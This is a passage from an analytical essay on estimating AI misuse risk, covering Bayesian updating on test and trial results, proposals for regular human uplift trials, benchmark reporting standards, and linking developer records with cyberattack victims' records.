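| The developer confirms a break-in and judges that the model was essential to it | 60% | 20% | 3 | 49% |

The test doubles the odds to 0.5, the trial lowers them to about 0.32, and the misuse case raises them to about 0.95, which is a probability of 49%.

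The trial's null result changes the probability little because the trial is small and has only a 40% chance of detecting a doubling. With a 95% chance, the same result would have cut the probability from 33% to less than 3%.

The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed adjusted their estimates by a similar amount when they learned the laboratory trial's result. Their median estimate of the probability of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which multiplies the odds by about two-thirds. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

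Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the findings are independent of each other once we assume that the claim is true, or that it is false. In the example, they might not be, because the developer's investigators would know that the model had scored well on the hacking test. This could make them more likely to conclude that the model was essential to the break-in. If, having seen the score, they would reach that conclusion 60% of the time when the claim is true and 40% when it is false, the ratio for the misuse case would be 1.5 instead of 3, and the final probability would be 32% instead of 49%.

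For the same reason, Microsoft's comments on the Russian hackers' use of AI shouldn't count as a fully separate finding, since Anthropic and OpenAI helped with its investigation.

### Regular trials

Larger trials would make this kind of reasoning much more reliable, but companies release models too quickly for them. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, according to the post on METR's website about the laboratory trial. Four frontier models came out during that trial, and its results appeared in February 2026, nearly eight months after it began.

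The post proposes running trials about twice a year, independent of model releases. Companies would keep testing each new model with benchmarks, and the trials would show whether the benchmark scores still reflected what people could do. If every trial took eight months from start to publication, the models in the latest published result would always be at least eight months old, reaching 14 months just before the next result.

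The proposal assumes that a company can restrict a model after release if a trial finds a danger. Waiting until then may be acceptable if the model runs on the company's own servers and misuse in the meantime is unlikely. It doesn't work if people have already downloaded the model.

Cost is a smaller obstacle to human trials than it might seem. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, while the METR post estimates that the VCT cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. A developer can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but this matters less if models outscore the experts within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is relatively cheap once the participants are there. According to the post, the main shortage is skilled staff, particularly people who can organize such a trial.

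A more serious limitation is that two trials a year could teach us little about benchmarks. With three models in each, they would produce six results a year. Vaccaro and colleagues want to predict uplift from several benchmark scores at once, which would require many more results. Individual results are also noisy. Their review of earlier studies includes two Anthropic trials in which people used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The uplift ratio was 2.1 in one and 1.5 in the other. If the model was the same, the difference must have come from the participants, the setup, the grading or chance.

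Results also depend on the choice of benchmark. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Harder tasks still distinguish between models, and recent gains have been concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks. A trial could compare an older and a newer model with very different scores on those tasks. If people did equally well with both, the newer model's higher score would be less worrying.

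### Forecasts and standards

Registering forecasts before a trial's results are known takes little effort and makes the results more useful. Without Parry and colleagues' survey, experts could have claimed afterwards that they had never expected much uplift. Parry and colleagues also asked the experts how future results would change their estimates of outbreak risk. If half of the participants in a repeat trial completed the core tasks, the median estimate would rise to 1.3%. A government could use such answers to decide in advance which result would justify stronger safeguards.

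Predicting the trial accurately doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of outbreaks, though. The 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. That difference is small given how widely the forecasts varied, and nobody can check yet which estimate was better.

Developers could make similar predictions about their own tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard, developed in consultation with 23 experts, for reporting benchmark results in chemistry and biology. Developers following it would state which results would prove their conclusions wrong, whether they registered those conditions in advance, and how they expect models to perform in the near future. For its decision on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic would state what evidence would show that the stronger safeguards weren't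 needed.

STREAM also asks for the exact model version, the number of test runs, the safeguards in place and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. With these details, readers would have to guess much less when comparing scores. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body instead.

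But STREAM is a standard for reporting tests, not for designing them. A developer could follow it perfectly and still treat a written virology exam as a measure of laboratory skill. STREAM also has only preliminary guidance on uplift trials.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers trials in much more detail. Its 33 guidelines address whether a trial measures the right skill, whether AI caused the difference, who the result applies to, whether the statistics support it and whether others can check it.

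The guidelines favour keeping the same model versions throughout a trial, so that readers know which models the result applies to. The laboratory trial added new models as they came out, which was closer to real life but made it harder to attribute the result to any one model. The guidelines also warn about people in the control group secretly using AI. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

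A bigger disagreement is about how strong the evidence should be. The guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, instead of the usual 5%. This reduces false alarms but makes real dangers easier to miss unless the trial is larger. Researchers would need about 150 people per group, instead of 78, to have an 80% chance of detecting a tripling in the laboratory trial's completion rate with the same one-sided test.

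Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They would keep the 5% threshold and require at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. This is the better approach for deciding on safeguards, because a company can relax an unnecessary precaution later. However, their example is a fivefold increase, and a trial designed to detect an effect that large could easily miss a doubling, which might also matter if many people were trying.

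### Connecting developers' records with victims' records

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and threat-intelligence teams create a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. Developers can see what users asked a model to do, but the activity on the network is visible to victims and security firms. Outsiders have so far been able to connect the two in only a few public cases, such as the Russian campaign and the Hugging Face break-in.

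A database could also help estimate the detection rate. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. Investigators could compare two lists of attacks in the same way. Suppose that in one year developers find 40 AI-assisted campaigns, security firms find 50, and ten campaigns are on both lists. The developers found 10 of the security firms' 50, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all campaigns, there were 40 / 0.2 = 200 in total. The two lists contain 80 different campaigns, so 120 would have gone unnoticed.

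This only works if the two groups find campaigns independently. If developers tip off the security firms, more campaigns will appear on both lists and the estimate will be too low. If 20 campaigns were on both lists instead of 10, the estimate would fall from 200 to 100. The database would therefore have to record who found each campaign first and whom they told. It would still miss most attackers who run a freely available model on their own computers, because no developer can see them.

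Wide access could also help attackers learn which of their traces investigators recognize. The database's operators could instead publish the number of cases and how each was discovered, and share the technical traces only with selected organizations, as Anthropic did for GTG-1002. Outsiders could then estimate how much misuse goes undetected, though they could not verify a particular case.

The method would be of little use in biology. Developers have reported only a few worrying cases, none of them an attack, so there are no victims whose records could provide a second list.
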